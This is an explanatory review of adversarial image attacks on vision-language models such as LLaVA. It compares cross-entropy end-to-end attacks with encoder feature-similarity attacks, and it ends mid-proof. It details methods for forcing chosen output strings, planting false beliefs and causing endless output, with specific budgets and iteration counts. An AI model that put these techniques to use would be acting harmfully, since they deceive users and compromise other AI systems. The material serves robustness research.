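# Attacking the vision encoder or the whole model: feature-similarity and cross-entropy objectives for adversarial images

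## What is being attacked, and what counts as success?

A vision-language model is a neural network that takes an image and some text and produces text. Given a photograph and the question "What animal is this?", it might answer "A cow". Much of the research on attacks uses models like LLaVA and MiniGPT-4 because anyone can download their weights.

An adversarial image is one that has been slightly and deliberately altered to make a model get it wrong. The change is usually too faint for a person to notice. Attackers find it by optimisation, choosing a measure of the model's error and adjusting the pixels to increase it.

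There are two main choices for the number an attack optimizes. One is computed from the words the whole model outputs. The other is computed only from the features inside the vision encoder, the part of the model that turns the image into lists of numbers. Both can ruin a model's answers. It is hard to tell which works better because researchers have tested them with different limits on the change to the image, different access to the model and different ways of scoring the result.

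### From image to answer

LLaVA is the usual test case, and its design is simple. *Visual Instruction Tuning* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2023) introduced the first version, which joins two existing networks, CLIP's image encoder and the language model Vicuna, with one small connecting layer. Attack papers most often use LLaVA-1.5, introduced in *Improved Baselines with Visual Instruction Tuning* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2023), which has a better connecting layer and takes larger images.

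Suppose the input is a photograph of a cow, resized to 336 × 336 pixels. The encoder, CLIP ViT-L/14, cuts it into a 24 × 24 grid of 576 patches, each 14 × 14 pixels. It turns each patch into a vector, and its layers repeatedly mix information between these vectors. The encoder outputs one vector of 1,024 numbers per patch, called a patch token.

The encoder also has one vector that belongs to no patch, the class token, which *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (2020) uses to represent the whole image. CLIP depends on this token to summarize an image. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021) trains CLIP on 400 million images with accompanying texts, pulling each image's summary vector towards the vector of its own text and pushing it away from those of other texts. But LLaVA-style models generally answer from the patch tokens, which matters a good deal when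 choosing which features to attack.

The projector then converts each patch token from 1,024 numbers to 4,096, the size of the vectors that the 7-billion-parameter Vicuna uses for words. The projector was a single matrix multiplication in the first LLaVA and is a two-layer network in LLaVA-1.5. The model joins the projected patches to the tokens of the question (*Comparison Visual Instruction Tuning*, 2024), and the language model writes its answer one token at a time. At every step, it assigns a probability to each possible next token based on the image, the question and the answer so far. The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens.

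The whole chain fits on one line. With slightly different letters, this is how Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Grounding-Driven Attack*, write it:

$$y = L(M(f(x)),\, t)$$

Here $x$ is the image, $t$ the text prompt, $f$ the vision encoder, $M$ the projector, $L$ the language model and $y$ the answer.

An attacker can compute a loss, the number to optimise, at two points in this pipeline. An end-to-end attack computes it after $L$, using a cross-entropy loss that measures how improbable a given answer is under the model. An encoder attack does not use $M$ or $L$ and computes the loss right after $f$, using a feature-similarity loss that measures how far the encoder's vectors have moved from their original values, or how close they have come to those of another image.

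The second option is more practical than it might look, because Liu and colleagues kept the encoder's weights frozen throughout LLaVA's training and trained only the projector and the language model. The encoder inside LLaVA is therefore the same CLIP network that anyone can download separately. An attacker who has never run LLaVA can still have an exact copy of the part that processes the image.

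### The perturbation and its budget

Write the altered image as $x + \delta$, where $\delta$ is the perturbation: one small number added to each colour value of each pixel. Without a limit on $\delta$ the problem would be trivial, since the attacker could replace the cow with a picture of a bus. The limit is the perturbation budget, $\epsilon$. In most of this research it caps the largest change to any single value:

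$$\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon$$

Image files usually store each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255. Researchers often rescale these values to run from 0 to 1, so one step becomes 1/255 and a budget of 4/255 allows four steps up or down. If a pixel's red value is 120, the attacker may set it anywhere from 116 to 124, a change of at most about 1.6 per cent of the full range. The attacker may change every value at once, and a 336 by 336 colour image has 338,688 of them. Each change has a negligible effect alone, but the effects add up in the same direction, which gives these attacks much of their power.

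Papers differ in the budgets they use and in how they define and write them, so two attacks with the same stated budget may not have been allowed the same changes. *VEAttack* (Mei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses 2/255 and 4/255 for its main tests and up to 16/255 when the image has to fool a model with a different encoder. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Large Vision-Language Models* (Zhao, Pang and colleagues, 2023) gives its budget as 8 on the 0-to-255 scale, which is the same as 8/255. Zhang and colleagues treat $\epsilon$ as an average over the image and allow larger changes in the regions that matter to a caption, so some pixels may change by more than $\epsilon$.

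The budget also does not measure what people notice. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) used a cap of this kind as a stand-in for visual similarity and left fuller notions of similarity to future work.

The standard way to search for $\delta$ within the budget is projected gradient descent, or PGD. It is a short loop:

1. Start from the clean image, or from a random point within the budget.
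2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels. For each colour value, this shows whether a small increase would raise the loss or lower it.
3. Move every value by a small fixed step in the direction that raises the loss.
4. Clip any value that has left the budget back to its edge, and keep all values within the valid 0-to-255 range.
5. Go back to step 2, typically for a hundred rounds or so.

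In symbols, with $J$ for the loss, $\alpha$ for the step size and $\Pi$ for the clipping:

$$x^{k+1} = \Pi\left(x^{k} + \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}\left(\nabla_x J(x^{k})\right)\right)$$

The sign function keeps only the gradient's sign, so every value with a nonzero gradient moves by the same amount. Suppose again that a red value starts at 120, and that it can change by at most four in steps of one. If each step raises the value, it reaches 124 after four rounds. The fifth round would take it to 125, but clipping returns it to 124. If the gradient later changes sign because other pixels have changed, the value comes down again. An older attack, the fast gradient sign method, takes one large step. PGD does better because it recomputes the gradient before each step.

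Mądry and colleagues tested this search by running it from 100,000 random starting points for each of several images. They found that the runs ended at different perturbations with very similar losses, and conjectured that no other gradient-based method would do much better. Their networks were small classifiers of handwritten digits and tiny photographs, so the result may not carry over to a model with billions of parameters. Even so, *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025) notes that PGD has become the standard benchmark attack. It is also useful for comparing objectives, because replacing cross-entropy with feature similarity as the loss $J$ changes only step 2 of the loop.

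### Access and goals

Step 2 needs a gradient, and to compute it exactly the attacker needs the weights of every part of the model between the pixels and the loss. A white-box attacker can compute gradients through the whole model. A gray-box attacker has only the vision encoder. A black-box attacker has none of the victim's weights, but may still be able to send the victim images and read its replies. Zhang and colleagues study a stricter black-box case, in which the attacker can't query the victim before the final attempt.

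A black-box attacker usually optimises the image on a substitute model, called the surrogate, and then gives it to the model under attack, called the victim. If the attack also succeeds on the victim, it has transferred. An attack can also transfer to a new question or task, for instance when an image optimised to make captions wrong also makes answers to questions wrong.

The attacker's access to the victim model is separate from the choice of loss. An image optimised on CLIP's features is a gray-box attack on LLaVA, which contains that same encoder, but a black-box attack on a model with a different encoder. Zhang and colleagues note that most studies of encoder attacks have assumed a victim whose encoder is the same as the surrogate or very similar to it. This assumption favours the attacker, so a high score obtained under it is weak evidence of how well the attack works on other victims.

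Attacks also differ in their goals. An untargeted attack succeeds if the answer is wrong in any way, while a targeted attack has to produce something the attacker chose in advance. For example, Zhao and colleagues perturbed a picture of an armchair shaped like an avocado towards the target "A hand drawn sketch of a Porsche 911". BLIP-2, a captioning model, then described a pencil drawing of a small sports car. The words differ from the target, but the meaning is close enough that most people would count the attack as a success. Targeted attacks are harder because far more answers are wrong than have one particular meaning. The PGD loop is nearly the same for both, except that a targeted attacker changes the pixels to reduce the distance to the target, while an untargeted attacker changes them to increase the distance from the truth.

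### How researchers score the damage

For captions, the usual measure is CIDEr, which Vedantam, Zitnick and Parikh (2014), in *CIDEr*, designed to test how closely a caption resembles what most people would write. It reduces words to their stems and lists every run of one to four words in the caption. Each run gets a weight, which is high if the run is frequent in the caption at hand and low if it turns up in the descriptions of many other images. "Cow" counts for a lot and "in a" for almost nothing. The score for runs of length $n$ is the average cosine similarity between the weights $g^n$ of the candidate caption $c$ and those of the $m$ human reference captions $s_j$:

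$$\mathrm{CIDEr}_n(c) = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m} \frac{g^n(c)\cdot g^n(s_j)}{\|g^n(c)\|\,\|g^n(s_j)\|}$$

The final score averages this over the four lengths. *Microsoft COCO Captions* (2015) adopted a variant, CIDEr-D, with penalties that make the score harder to game. Reported scores can exceed 100. On the COCO photographs, Mei and colleagues report a score for LLaVA-1.5-7B of 115.5 on clean images and 7.1 after their encoder attack at 4/255.

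A fall like that means the captions have almost nothing distinctive in common with the human ones, but it doesn't show what the captions say instead. A fluent description of a bus, a sentence of the attacker's choosing and a string of gibberish would all score near zero, so a low CIDEr is evidence only of untargeted success. The measure can also miss small but decisive errors. Hessel, Holtzman and colleagues (2021), in *CLIPScore*, tested it on pairs of captions that differed in one noun phrase, such as "motorcycle" against "bicycle". With a single human reference, CIDEr scored the true caption higher in only 82.5 per cent of pairs.

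The size of the damage also depends on the measure. Mei and colleagues report that the attack that cut CIDEr by 94 per cent cut ROUGE-L by 46 per cent on the same captions. ROUGE-L measures overlapping word sequences without discounting the common ones. Percentage drops in different measures therefore can't be compared directly.

For questions about images, the measure is question-answering accuracy. *VQA* (2015), which introduced the benchmark behind it, collected ten human answers to each question and scored a model's answer as

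$$\text{accuracy} = \min\left(\frac{\text{number of people who gave that answer}}{3},\, 1\right)$$

In VQA scoring, an answer that two annotators gave earns two thirds of a point, and one that three or more gave earns full marks. The match has to be exact, apart from capitals, punctuation, articles and the spelling of numbers, so a model that starts replying in whole sentences can lose marks while still being right. A worse problem is that the scoring can give marks too easily. *Visual Question Answering* (2016), a survey of the field, found that contradictory answers can both earn full marks when the annotators disagreed, and that always answering "yes" scores 71 per cent on yes/no questions. A model can therefore score well on some questions without using the image at all. The attack by Mei and colleagues lowers LLaVA-1.5-7B's score on the VQAv2 question set from 74.5 to 38.4 per cent,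 and some of the remaining score probably comes from guessing based on the wording of the question.

Attack success rate is the share of attempts that work, but "work" has no fixed meaning, so the rate means little without its definition. Zhang and colleagues count a transfer as successful if the victim's output differs from the correct label. That is reasonable for a one-word answer. Applied literally to captions, it would count "a cow standing in a field" as a success when the correct caption is "a cow in a field". In a test where the model must find the caption belonging to an image, Mei and colleagues count a success whenever the right caption is missing from the top results, so the rate depends on whether that means the top one or the top ten. For targeted attacks, evaluators must also decide how close the output has to be to the target, as the sports car example shows.

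The last measure, CLIP score, uses CLIP to measure similarity. Hessel and colleagues define it as the cosine similarity between CLIP's vectors for an image and its caption, with negative values set to zero and the result multiplied by 2.5. Their version needs no human-written references. Zhao and colleagues use the name for two different comparisons. In one test they compare the adversarial image with the target text, and in another they compare the victim's reply, which is also text, with the target text.

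The second version can measure targeted success, which CIDEr against the original captions can't, but a score well above zero doesn't by itself show that an attack worked. Even on clean images, whose content has nothing to do with the randomly chosen target, the six models in the study have average scores between 0.39 and 0.46. LLaVA scored 0.400 under one of the attacks, only slightly above its 0.388 with no attack. The same attack had a real effect on BLIP, a smaller captioning model, raising its score from 0.450 to 0.755.

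The image-to-text version has a deeper flaw, because an attacker can optimise an image against the same model that scores it. Zhao and colleagues generated pictures of what the target text described, and one version of CLIP gave them an average score of 0.313. They also made imperceptible changes to photographs of other things, optimising directly on that same CLIP. These adversarial images scored 0.570, a far better match to the text by this measure.

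## How does an end-to-end attack with cross-entropy work?

An end-to-end attack starts from a piece of text. The attacker computes how probable the whole model makes that text, given the altered image and the prompt, and then adjusts the pixels to make it more probable or less. For a text of $n$ tokens, $y_1$ to $y_n$, the loss is

$$J(\delta) = -\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log p(y_i \mid y_1, \dots, y_{i-1},\; x+\delta,\; t)$$

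Each term is minus the logarithm of one token's probability, given the tokens before it. The logarithm turns the product of the probabilities into a sum, which is useful because the product quickly becomes too small to compute with. For example, a sentence of twenty tokens, each with a probability of 1 per cent, has a probability of $10^{-40}$.

*Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (Malik, Naseer and Khan, 2026) writes the attack with the same formula used to train the model. Training changes the weights to lower the loss on the correct text, while the attack keeps the weights fixed and changes the image. An untargeted attack raises the loss on the correct text, and a targeted attack lowers the loss on different text that the attacker chooses.

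### A three-token example

The correct caption for the earlier photograph of the cow is "a brown cow", and the attacker wants the model to write "a red bus". This example assumes that each word is one token. The probabilities below are invented, and the logarithms are natural.

| Text | Image | 1st token | 2nd token | 3rd token | Product | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a brown cow | clean | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.36 | 1.02 |
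| a brown cow | after untargeted attack | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.02 | 0.0014 | 6.57 |
| a red bus | clean | 0.8 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.0004 | 7.82 |
| a red bus | after targeted attack | 0.95 | 0.9 | 0.98 | 0.84 | 0.18 |

The 0.05 in the third row is the probability of "bus" after "a red". If the model were generating its own text, it would probably have written "a brown" and would never have predicted a word after "a red". The attacker instead feeds in the first two words of the target. This is called teacher forcing, and there are two good reasons for it.

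The attack fixes the target text in advance for two reasons. First, letting the model choose each word gives no useful gradient, because a tiny change to a pixel usually leaves the chosen word the same and occasionally swaps it for another. With fixed text, every probability in the sum varies smoothly with the pixels. Second, fixing the text makes the attack faster, because the model can score all the tokens in a single pass and the search can start raising the probability of "bus" before the model is close to writing "red".

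When the attacker shows the finished image to the model, the model isn't given the earlier words and has to continue from the words it has generated. This isn't a problem for a targeted attack once the loss is low. If every target token has more than half the probability after the tokens before it, a model that always picks the most likely token will write "a", then "red", then "bus".

The untargeted attack has no such guarantee, because its loss has no upper limit and the search can raise it a lot by making one unimportant word unlikely. Cutting the probability of "a" from 0.8 to 0.0001 adds about 9 to the loss, more than everything in the second row. The model might still write "the brown cow", so a high loss on one correct caption doesn't mean the model's caption is wrong.

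### How fast the attack works

Schlarmann and Hein (2023), in *On the Adversarial Robustness of Multi-Modal Foundation Models*, ran both versions on OpenFlamingo, an open model that joins a CLIP encoder to a 7-billion-parameter language model. They used APGD, a form of PGD that sets its own step size. On 100 COCO photographs, with a budget of only 1/255, the results depended heavily on the number of rounds:

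| Rounds | CIDEr after untargeted attack | Targeted success (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73.88 | 0 |
| 10 | 38.57 | 0 |
| 100 | 19.39 | 12 |
| 500 | 15.72 | 56 |
| 1,000 | 11.31 | 69 |
| 5,000 | 7.49 | 83 |

Ten rounds do a lot of damage in an untargeted attack but achieve nothing in a targeted one, which needs every token to be right. Longer targets are harder for the same reason. With 500 rounds at 1/255, the model produced "Please reset your password" for 52 per cent of images, but a longer false sentence about a vaccine for only 4 per cent. At 4/255, the rates rose to 100 and 84 per cent.

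The captions from untargeted attacks are often fluent. After a change of 1/255 to a photograph of a couple at a restaurant table, the model wrote "A model of a model railway station." At 4/255 some captions became incoherent, and the model repeated the words "spider web" for a picture of giraffes. The average CIDEr score at 4/255 was 1.69. Schlarmann and Hein got 3.01 by shuffling the human captions at random, so the attacked model's captions scored lower than human captions written for other photographs.

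### Forcing an exact string

An end-to-end attack with cross-entropy lets the attacker specify the exact wording of the model's output, such as a particular web address, down to the last character. A feature-similarity loss can move an image's features towards those of a picture of a bus, and the model will then describe a bus, but the loss doesn't specify which words it uses.

This attack works well when the attacker has full access to the model and runs enough rounds. In *Robust CLIP*, Schlarmann, Singh and colleagues (2024) tried six target texts on 25 images each with LLaVA-1.5-7B, using 10,000 rounds of APGD. All 150 attempts succeeded with pixel changes of at most 2/255, which they describe as completely imperceptible. The attack was much less successful with 500 rounds, so a failed targeted attack may only mean that the researchers stopped too early.

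In *Image Hijacks*, Bailey, Ong and colleagues (2024) attempted the harder task of finding one image that would produce the same sentence whatever the user asked. They summed the loss over 52,000 written instructions, most of them unrelated to the picture, and tested the image on 1,000 held-out instructions, counting only outputs that matched the target exactly. On a 13-billion-parameter LLaVA, the attack succeeded 94 per cent of the time at 4/255 and never at 2/255. *Robust CLIP* reported a perfect score at 2/255, probably largely because its images did not have to work for any instruction, although the models and search methods differed too.

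Bailey and colleagues also tried optimising an image so that its features would come close to those of a written instruction. They found, as another group had before them, that image and text features stay too far apart for this to affect the model's behaviour much. Their test was informal, but it suggests why an attacker with a specific text in mind would optimise the image using the model's output instead.

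They also used cross-entropy with a full set of probabilities $q$ over the vocabulary at each position as the target, instead of a fixed sentence. Each term of the loss is then $-\sum_v q(v)\log p(v)$. They recorded the probabilities that LLaVA produced when given a text prompt saying that the Eiffel Tower had moved to Rome, then searched for an image that would produce the same probabilities without that prompt. With no limit on the changes to the image, LLaVA's answers fitted the false location on 85 per cent of 20 test questions. This fell to 10 per cent when changes were limited to 16/255, and to zero at 4/255. Making a model repeat one sentence evidently takes a much smaller change to the image than making it answer varied questions as if something false were true.

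### Control of single tokens

*Attention! You Vision Language Model Could Be Maliciously Manipulated* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduces an attack for the same purpose, the Vision-language Model Manipulation Attack (VMA). VMA maximises the probability of the whole target text, which is the same as minimising the cross-entropy. Its search method is new. Wang and colleagues report that ordinary PGD failed to produce chosen texts on LLaVA, which they attribute to small errors that build up from step to step and to the abrupt clipping at the edge of the budget.

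They removed the clipping with a change of variable. Let $a$ be the lowest value that the budget allows for a pixel and $b$ the highest. The attacker optimises an unrestricted number $z$ and computes the pixel from it:

$$x_{\text{adv}} = a + \sigma(z)\,(b-a), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Since $\sigma(z)$ always lies between 0 and 1, the pixel stays within the budget. For a red value of 120 and a budget of four steps, $a$ is 116 and $b$ is 124. Then $z = 0$ gives 120, $z = 2$ gives about 123, and larger values bring the pixel closer to 124 without exceeding it. VMA updates $z$ with Adam, a standard optimiser that keeps running averages of the gradient and of its square, so that one erratic round has less influence.

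Wang and colleagues tested 500 combinations of five prompts, ten images and ten target texts on each of four open models: LLaVA, Qwen2-VL, Phi-3 and DeepSeek-VL. The success rate averaged about 90 per cent and ranged from 78 to 100 per cent depending on the model and prompt. GPT-4o judged whether the target text had manipulated the response. This standard is looser than an exact match, so the 90 per cent can't be compared with the 94 per cent that Bailey and colleagues reported.

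The paper presents VMA as the first method to control each output token precisely. That claim is hard to reconcile with earlier work by Schlarmann and Hein, and by Bailey and colleagues, who had already forced models to output exact strings using relatives of PGD. Those attacks needed many iterations, so plain PGD may have failed partly because Wang and colleagues ran it for too few.

In their most distinctive experiment, Wang and colleagues made the token that ends an answer improbable, which kept the models writing. LLaVA described a photograph of a living room in 74 tokens and about 4 seconds. For the altered version, it wrote 10,000 tokens, the experiment's limit, and took 15 minutes. It is hard to see what target picture an attacker using feature similarity would choose for this, because a photograph can't show the end of an answer. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that longer target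 outputs are harder to force with VMA and that its images transfer poorly to models with other architectures.

### What the attacker has to supply

An end-to-end attack requires the weights of the whole model and a good deal of computing. To get the gradient, the attacker runs the image forward through the encoder, projector and language model and then works backwards through all three, once per round. Schlarmann and Hein held most of their tests to 500 rounds because they had limited computing power, and Bailey and colleagues allowed up to 12 hours on a data-centre graphics processor for a single image.

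An untargeted attacker also needs a correct text for every image, and the choice of text matters. VizWiz, a set of questions from blind users, has ten human answers per question, and one of them is often "unanswerable" even when others are accurate. Schlarmann and Hein avoided that label unless more than half of the annotators had chosen it. An attacker can avoid the need for human labels by using the model's own answer to the clean image as the text to move away from. A targeted attacker doesn't need a correct text, because the target text is the same whatever the image shows.

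The third requirement is the prompt. It appears in the loss, so the search finds pixels that work with that prompt but may not work with another. Luo, Gu and colleagues (2024), in *An Image Is Worth 1000 Lies*, measured this effect on OpenFlamingo at a budget of 16/255. They optimised images to make the model answer "unknown" and tested them with many other prompts. Images optimised with one prompt succeeded in 22 per cent of cases. The rate was 5 per cent for captioning prompts.

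The obvious remedy is to optimise over several prompts at once, and with ten prompts the success rate rose to 62 per cent. Beyond ten, further prompts added little. Luo and colleagues therefore let the prompts fight back. In their Cross-Prompt Attack, or CroPA, the search also adds a perturbation $\eta$ to the vectors that represent the prompt:

$$\min_{\delta}\;\max_{\eta}\; J(x+\delta,\; t+\eta)$$

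The image perturbation $\delta$ lowers the loss on the target text while $\eta$ raises it, so the image has to work against the most resistant versions of the prompt that the search can find. The attacker then discards $\eta$ and tests the image with ordinary prompts. Luo and colleagues found that each altered prompt vector was still closest to its original word. The search covered points between words that no written prompt could reach, which may be why adding more written prompts didn't close the gap.

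CroPA succeeded in 74 per cent of cases with the same ten prompts. The gain was uneven across tasks. On general questions about the image, the rate rose from 67 to 92 per cent, but on captioning it rose only from 31 to 34. The target text also mattered, in ways that are hard to explain. CroPA succeeded in 87 per cent of cases with "metaphor" but 55 per cent with "not sure", even though "not sure" seems the more natural answer to a question. *Revisiting CroPA* (2025), a later replication, confirmed that the method carries over to new prompts better than the simpler methods do, across various target texts.

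Researchers also still use the simpler remedy. *VisInject* (2026) draws one question at random from a pool of 60 at each step, and separately scores whether the image disrupts the answer and whether the answer contains the target phrase. Its 15 test questions come from the same pool, so success on them shows less about unfamiliar prompts than success on Bailey and colleagues' held-out instructions.

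### Combining several runs

Researchers who want to know how robust a model is need the strongest attack they can afford, and a single untargeted run is often not that. Schlarmann and Hein used one run per image, with one human caption or answer as the label. In *Robust CLIP*, Schlarmann and colleagues built a stronger procedure on top of it:

1. Run APGD for 100 rounds with one of the human captions or answers as the label, then do the same with others. Use half precision, which stores numbers in 16 bits and is fast.
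2. After each run, score the model's output, and stop attacking any image whose score has fallen below a threshold.
3. Attack the remaining images at single precision, which uses 32 bits. This is slower but more effective.
4. For questions, also run targeted attacks at single precision.

Using several labels addresses the weakness in the cow example. If one run only changes the model's caption from "a brown cow" to "the brown cow", another run can use "the brown cow" as its label. Dropping the images that earlier runs have already broken saves compute, because the most demanding runs are then used only on the rest. Later papers call this series of runs against one model an ensemble attack.

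Malik and colleagues report results for both versions on LLaVA-1.5-7B at 8/255, using 500 images per dataset. On COCO, one APGD run cut the CIDEr score from 121.30 to 6.34 and the ensemble cut it to 1.63, so the ensemble added little for captions. On VQAv2 questions, one run cut accuracy from 75.46 to 26.34 per cent, while the ensemble cut it to zero. The 26 per cent left after one run was due to the weaker attack, but could easily be mistaken for robustness in the model.

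The difference probably arises because VQA accepts several answers to the same question, so pushing the model away from one may just move it to another. The ensemble also makes repeated attempts, each checked against human references. It fairly measures what a well-equipped white-box attacker could do to the model, but it overstates how strong a single cross-entropy run is. Anyone comparing cross-entropy with encoder attacks has to state which version they used.

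### Newer models

Much of this evidence comes from LLaVA-1.5 and OpenFlamingo, both from 2023, though the VMA results extend it to three other model families. There is some evidence that vulnerability varies between models. *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* compares LLaVA-1.5-13B with Meta's Llama 3.2 Vision under untargeted PGD on VQAv2 questions. Llama was less accurate on clean images but lost less accuracy under attack, especially at larger budgets. Part of this difference may be due to Llama's lower clean accuracy, which left it less accuracy to lose.

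*Corrupted but Correct* (2026) combines the feature-similarity and cross-entropy objectives to attack Qwen2.5-VL-7B. The first stage uses neither the language model nor the prompt, and moves the encoder's features towards a target concept over 500 rounds. The second stage, which requires access to the whole model, refines the same perturbation end to end for another 500 rounds, with teacher forcing on the target caption. The perturbation budget is 16/255, four times what Bailey and colleagues needed on LLaVA.

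Even a pure end-to-end attack changes the encoder's features, because the language model receives the image only through them. On LLaVA, Malik and colleagues found a cosine similarity of only 0.53 between the projected features of clean and attacked images. When they added random noise to the attacked images, the similarity rose to 0.71 and the model recovered much of its performance. They concluded that the attack harms the model mainly through the visual features, although its loss has no term for them.

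## How does an attack on the encoder's features work?

An encoder attack needs a measure $D$ of the distance between two sets of features from the encoder $f$, usually squared error or one minus cosine similarity. There are two forms. The "away" form moves the features of the altered image as far as it can from those of the clean image:

$$\max_{\delta}\; D\big(f(x+\delta),\, f(x)\big)$$

The "toward" form moves them as close as it can to the features of a target image:

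$$\min_{\delta}\; D\big(f(x+\delta),\, f(x_{\text{target}})\big)$$

An away attacker needs only the photograph of the cow but cannot choose what the model describes instead. A toward attacker also needs a target, such as a picture of a bus. The target can also be a text, because CLIP places images and texts in a shared space.

*I See Dead People* (Lapid and Sipper, 2023), an early paper, uses both forms against ViT-GPT2, a small captioning model. The attack uses cosine similarity and adds a penalty on the overall size of the perturbation. After an away attack on the painting "American Gothic", the model produced the caption "A table with a bunch of stuffed animals on top of it". Across 1,000 photographs, with a budget of about 13/255, the CLIP score between image and caption fell from 0.273 to 0.166.

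Lapid and Sipper's evidence for the toward form is weaker. The score fell from 0.261 to 0.161, but it measures how well the caption matches the original photograph, so the drop is evidence only of untargeted success. They write that the model often produced the exact target caption, but they don't give a rate.

### Why the "away" form can't start from the clean image

At $\delta = 0$ the two sets of features in the away objective are identical. The distance between them is zero, which is the lowest it can be, and the gradient at a minimum is zero. For squared error it is

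$$\nabla_\delta \,\|f(x+\delta)-f(x)\|^2 = 2\,J^{\top}\big(f(x+\delta)-f(x)\big)$$

where $J$ is the matrix of how strongly each feature responds to each pixel value. The bracket is zero for the clean image, so PGD doesn't move any pixel, and the next round fails in the same way. Cosine similarity has the same problem, because the similarity of a vector to itself is already at its maximum of 1.

The solution is to start slightly off the clean image, usually by adding random noise. Suppose a feature changes by three times the change $\delta$ in one pixel. The squared distance is then $9\delta^2$, and its slope is $18\delta$. The slope is zero at $\delta = 0$ but 0.018 at $\delta = 0.001$. PGD takes a full step even when the slope is this small, because it uses only the slope's sign.

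The noise can therefore be tiny. *Breaking the weakest link to evade vision language models* (Zini, Addad and Kapusta, 2026) uses Gaussian noise with a scale of one millionth on pixel values from 0 to 1. The noise must not be lost to rounding, however, and 16-bit numbers are too coarse to represent a change of one millionth to most pixel values.

An attack that pushes the image's features toward a target's can start from the clean image, as Zini and colleagues do, because the two sets of features already differ. An untargeted cross-entropy attack can also start there, because the clean image is very unlikely to be exactly the image that maximizes the correct caption's probability.

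### How much harder "toward" is than "away"

Zini and colleagues ran both forms on four newer open models, using squared error on the encoder's output, 50 rounds and 1,000 ImageNet photographs. For the toward form they paired each photograph with another at random. A small language model then judged whether two one-sentence descriptions had the same content. An away attack succeeded if the description no longer matched that of the clean image, and a toward attack if it matched the target. These are the success rates at a budget of about 13/255:

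| Model | Away (%) | Toward (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Granite-Vision-3.2-2B | 99.8 | 41.2 |
| FastVLM-7B | 99.8 | 26.4 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 93.7 | 9.2 |
| Phi-3.5-Vision | 93.0 | 2.0 |

The away rates had a standard deviation of at most 1.3 points over four runs, so random variation in the starting noise probably has little effect on the average.

Zini and colleagues describe Phi-3.5-Vision as highly robust to targeted attack, but the 50 rounds they used may be too few. In the end-to-end tests on OpenFlamingo, most targeted attacks needed hundreds of rounds. On Phi-3.5-Vision, the success rate stayed below 2 per cent even when the perturbation budget was raised to about 51/255. The low rate could be due to the model, the search method or the features they attacked, and the experiment doesn't show which.

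### Class token or patch tokens?

The class token is the natural first feature to attack because it is CLIP's summary of the image, and Zhao and colleagues used it when they matched images to a target. But LLaVA generates its answers from the patch tokens, so an attack on the class token works only because the pixel changes that alter the class token also alter the patch tokens.

Wang, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Break the Visual Perception*, therefore brought in the patch tokens. Their method, VT-Attack, adds up three losses, all of the away kind:

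- The first moves each patch token away from its original value.
- The second sorts the clean image's patch tokens into clusters, which tend to follow objects and regions, and moves each token away from the centre of its cluster. A token can travel a long way from its old value and still be near that centre, so the first loss may leave the grouping intact.
- The third moves the class token away from CLIP's vector for the image's caption, so the attacker needs a caption.

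VT-Attack was tested on 1,000 ImageNet photographs with a perturbation limit of 8/255 and 1,000 rounds per image. LLaVA's captions had an average CLIP score (multiplied by 100) of 31.94 on clean images. The class-token loss alone cut this to 22.81, the plain patch loss to 20.83 and the cluster loss to 20.58. All three together reached 20.33, so the patch tokens account for nearly all of the damage. But the class-token loss's success didn't depend on how many objects the picture contained, whereas the two patch losses did worse on complicated pictures.

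VEAttack, from 2025, keeps only the patch tokens. It lowers the cosine similarity between their clean and altered values, and needs no caption. Mei and colleagues tested the choice directly by running the same attack on different tokens of LLaVA-1.5-7B's encoder. The budget here is 4/255, and POPE is a set of yes/no questions about whether an object is in the picture:

| Features attacked | COCO captions (CIDEr) | VQAv2 accuracy (%) | POPE (F1) |
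|---|---|---|---|
| none | 115.5 | 74.5 | 84.5 |
| class token | 25.5 | 50.0 | 59.1 |
| class and patch tokens | 10.5 | 42.0 | 46.0 |
| patch tokens | 7.1 | 38.4 | 42.8 |

Attacking the class token does a lot of harm, but attacking the patch tokens does more on every task. At 2/255, the gap on COCO is even wider (43.6 against 10.8). Attacking both is less effective than attacking the patch tokens alone, probably because the two losses often require different changes to the same pixels and the class-token part is mostly wasted.

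### The mathematical argument for patch tokens

Mei and colleagues also give two propositions to explain these results. The first is about how much the projector can shrink a change in the patch tokens. If the projector is a single matrix, the change's length after projection is at least its original length times the matrix's smallest singular value. They measured this value as about 0.597 on LLaVA-1.5-7B, so a change of length 10 in the features would reach the language model with a length of at least about 6. The argument holds for the first LLaVA but doesn't strictly apply to LLaVA-1.5, which has a two-layer projector. A large change in the features also doesn't necessarily change the meaning much.

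Proposition 2 compares the two kinds of token. Let $\Delta z_{cls}$ be the change that a class-token attack makes to the class token, and $\Delta z_v$ the change it makes to all $n$ patch tokens as a side effect. The length of $\Delta z_v$ is the square root of the sum of all its squared entries. The proposition puts a ceiling on the side effect:

$$\frac{\|\Delta z_v\|}{\|\Delta z_{cls}\|} \le \frac{3+e}{\sqrt{n}}, \qquad e \ll 1$$

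LLaVA-1.5 has 576 patches, so $\sqrt{n}$ is 24 and the ceiling is about 0.125. In other words, the patch tokens would move at most an eighth as far as the class token. The proof has four steps:

1. Take a single attention layer. Each token's new value is its old value plus a weighted average of the tokens' value vectors, which are the tokens multiplied by a learned matrix. Assume that the weights are nearly uniform, about $1/(n+1)$ each.
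2. Trace a change in the class token back to the layer's inputs. Nearly all of it lands on the class token's own old value, and each patch gets a share of about $1/(n+1)$.
3. Run the layer forwards again. Each patch now changes in three ways: it reads the altered class token, it reads the other altered patches, and it keeps its own share of the change. Each of these adds about $1/(n+1)$, so the total is $3/(n+1)$.
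4. Combine the $n$ patches. This multiplies the length by $\sqrt{n}$ and gives about $3/\sqrt{n}$.

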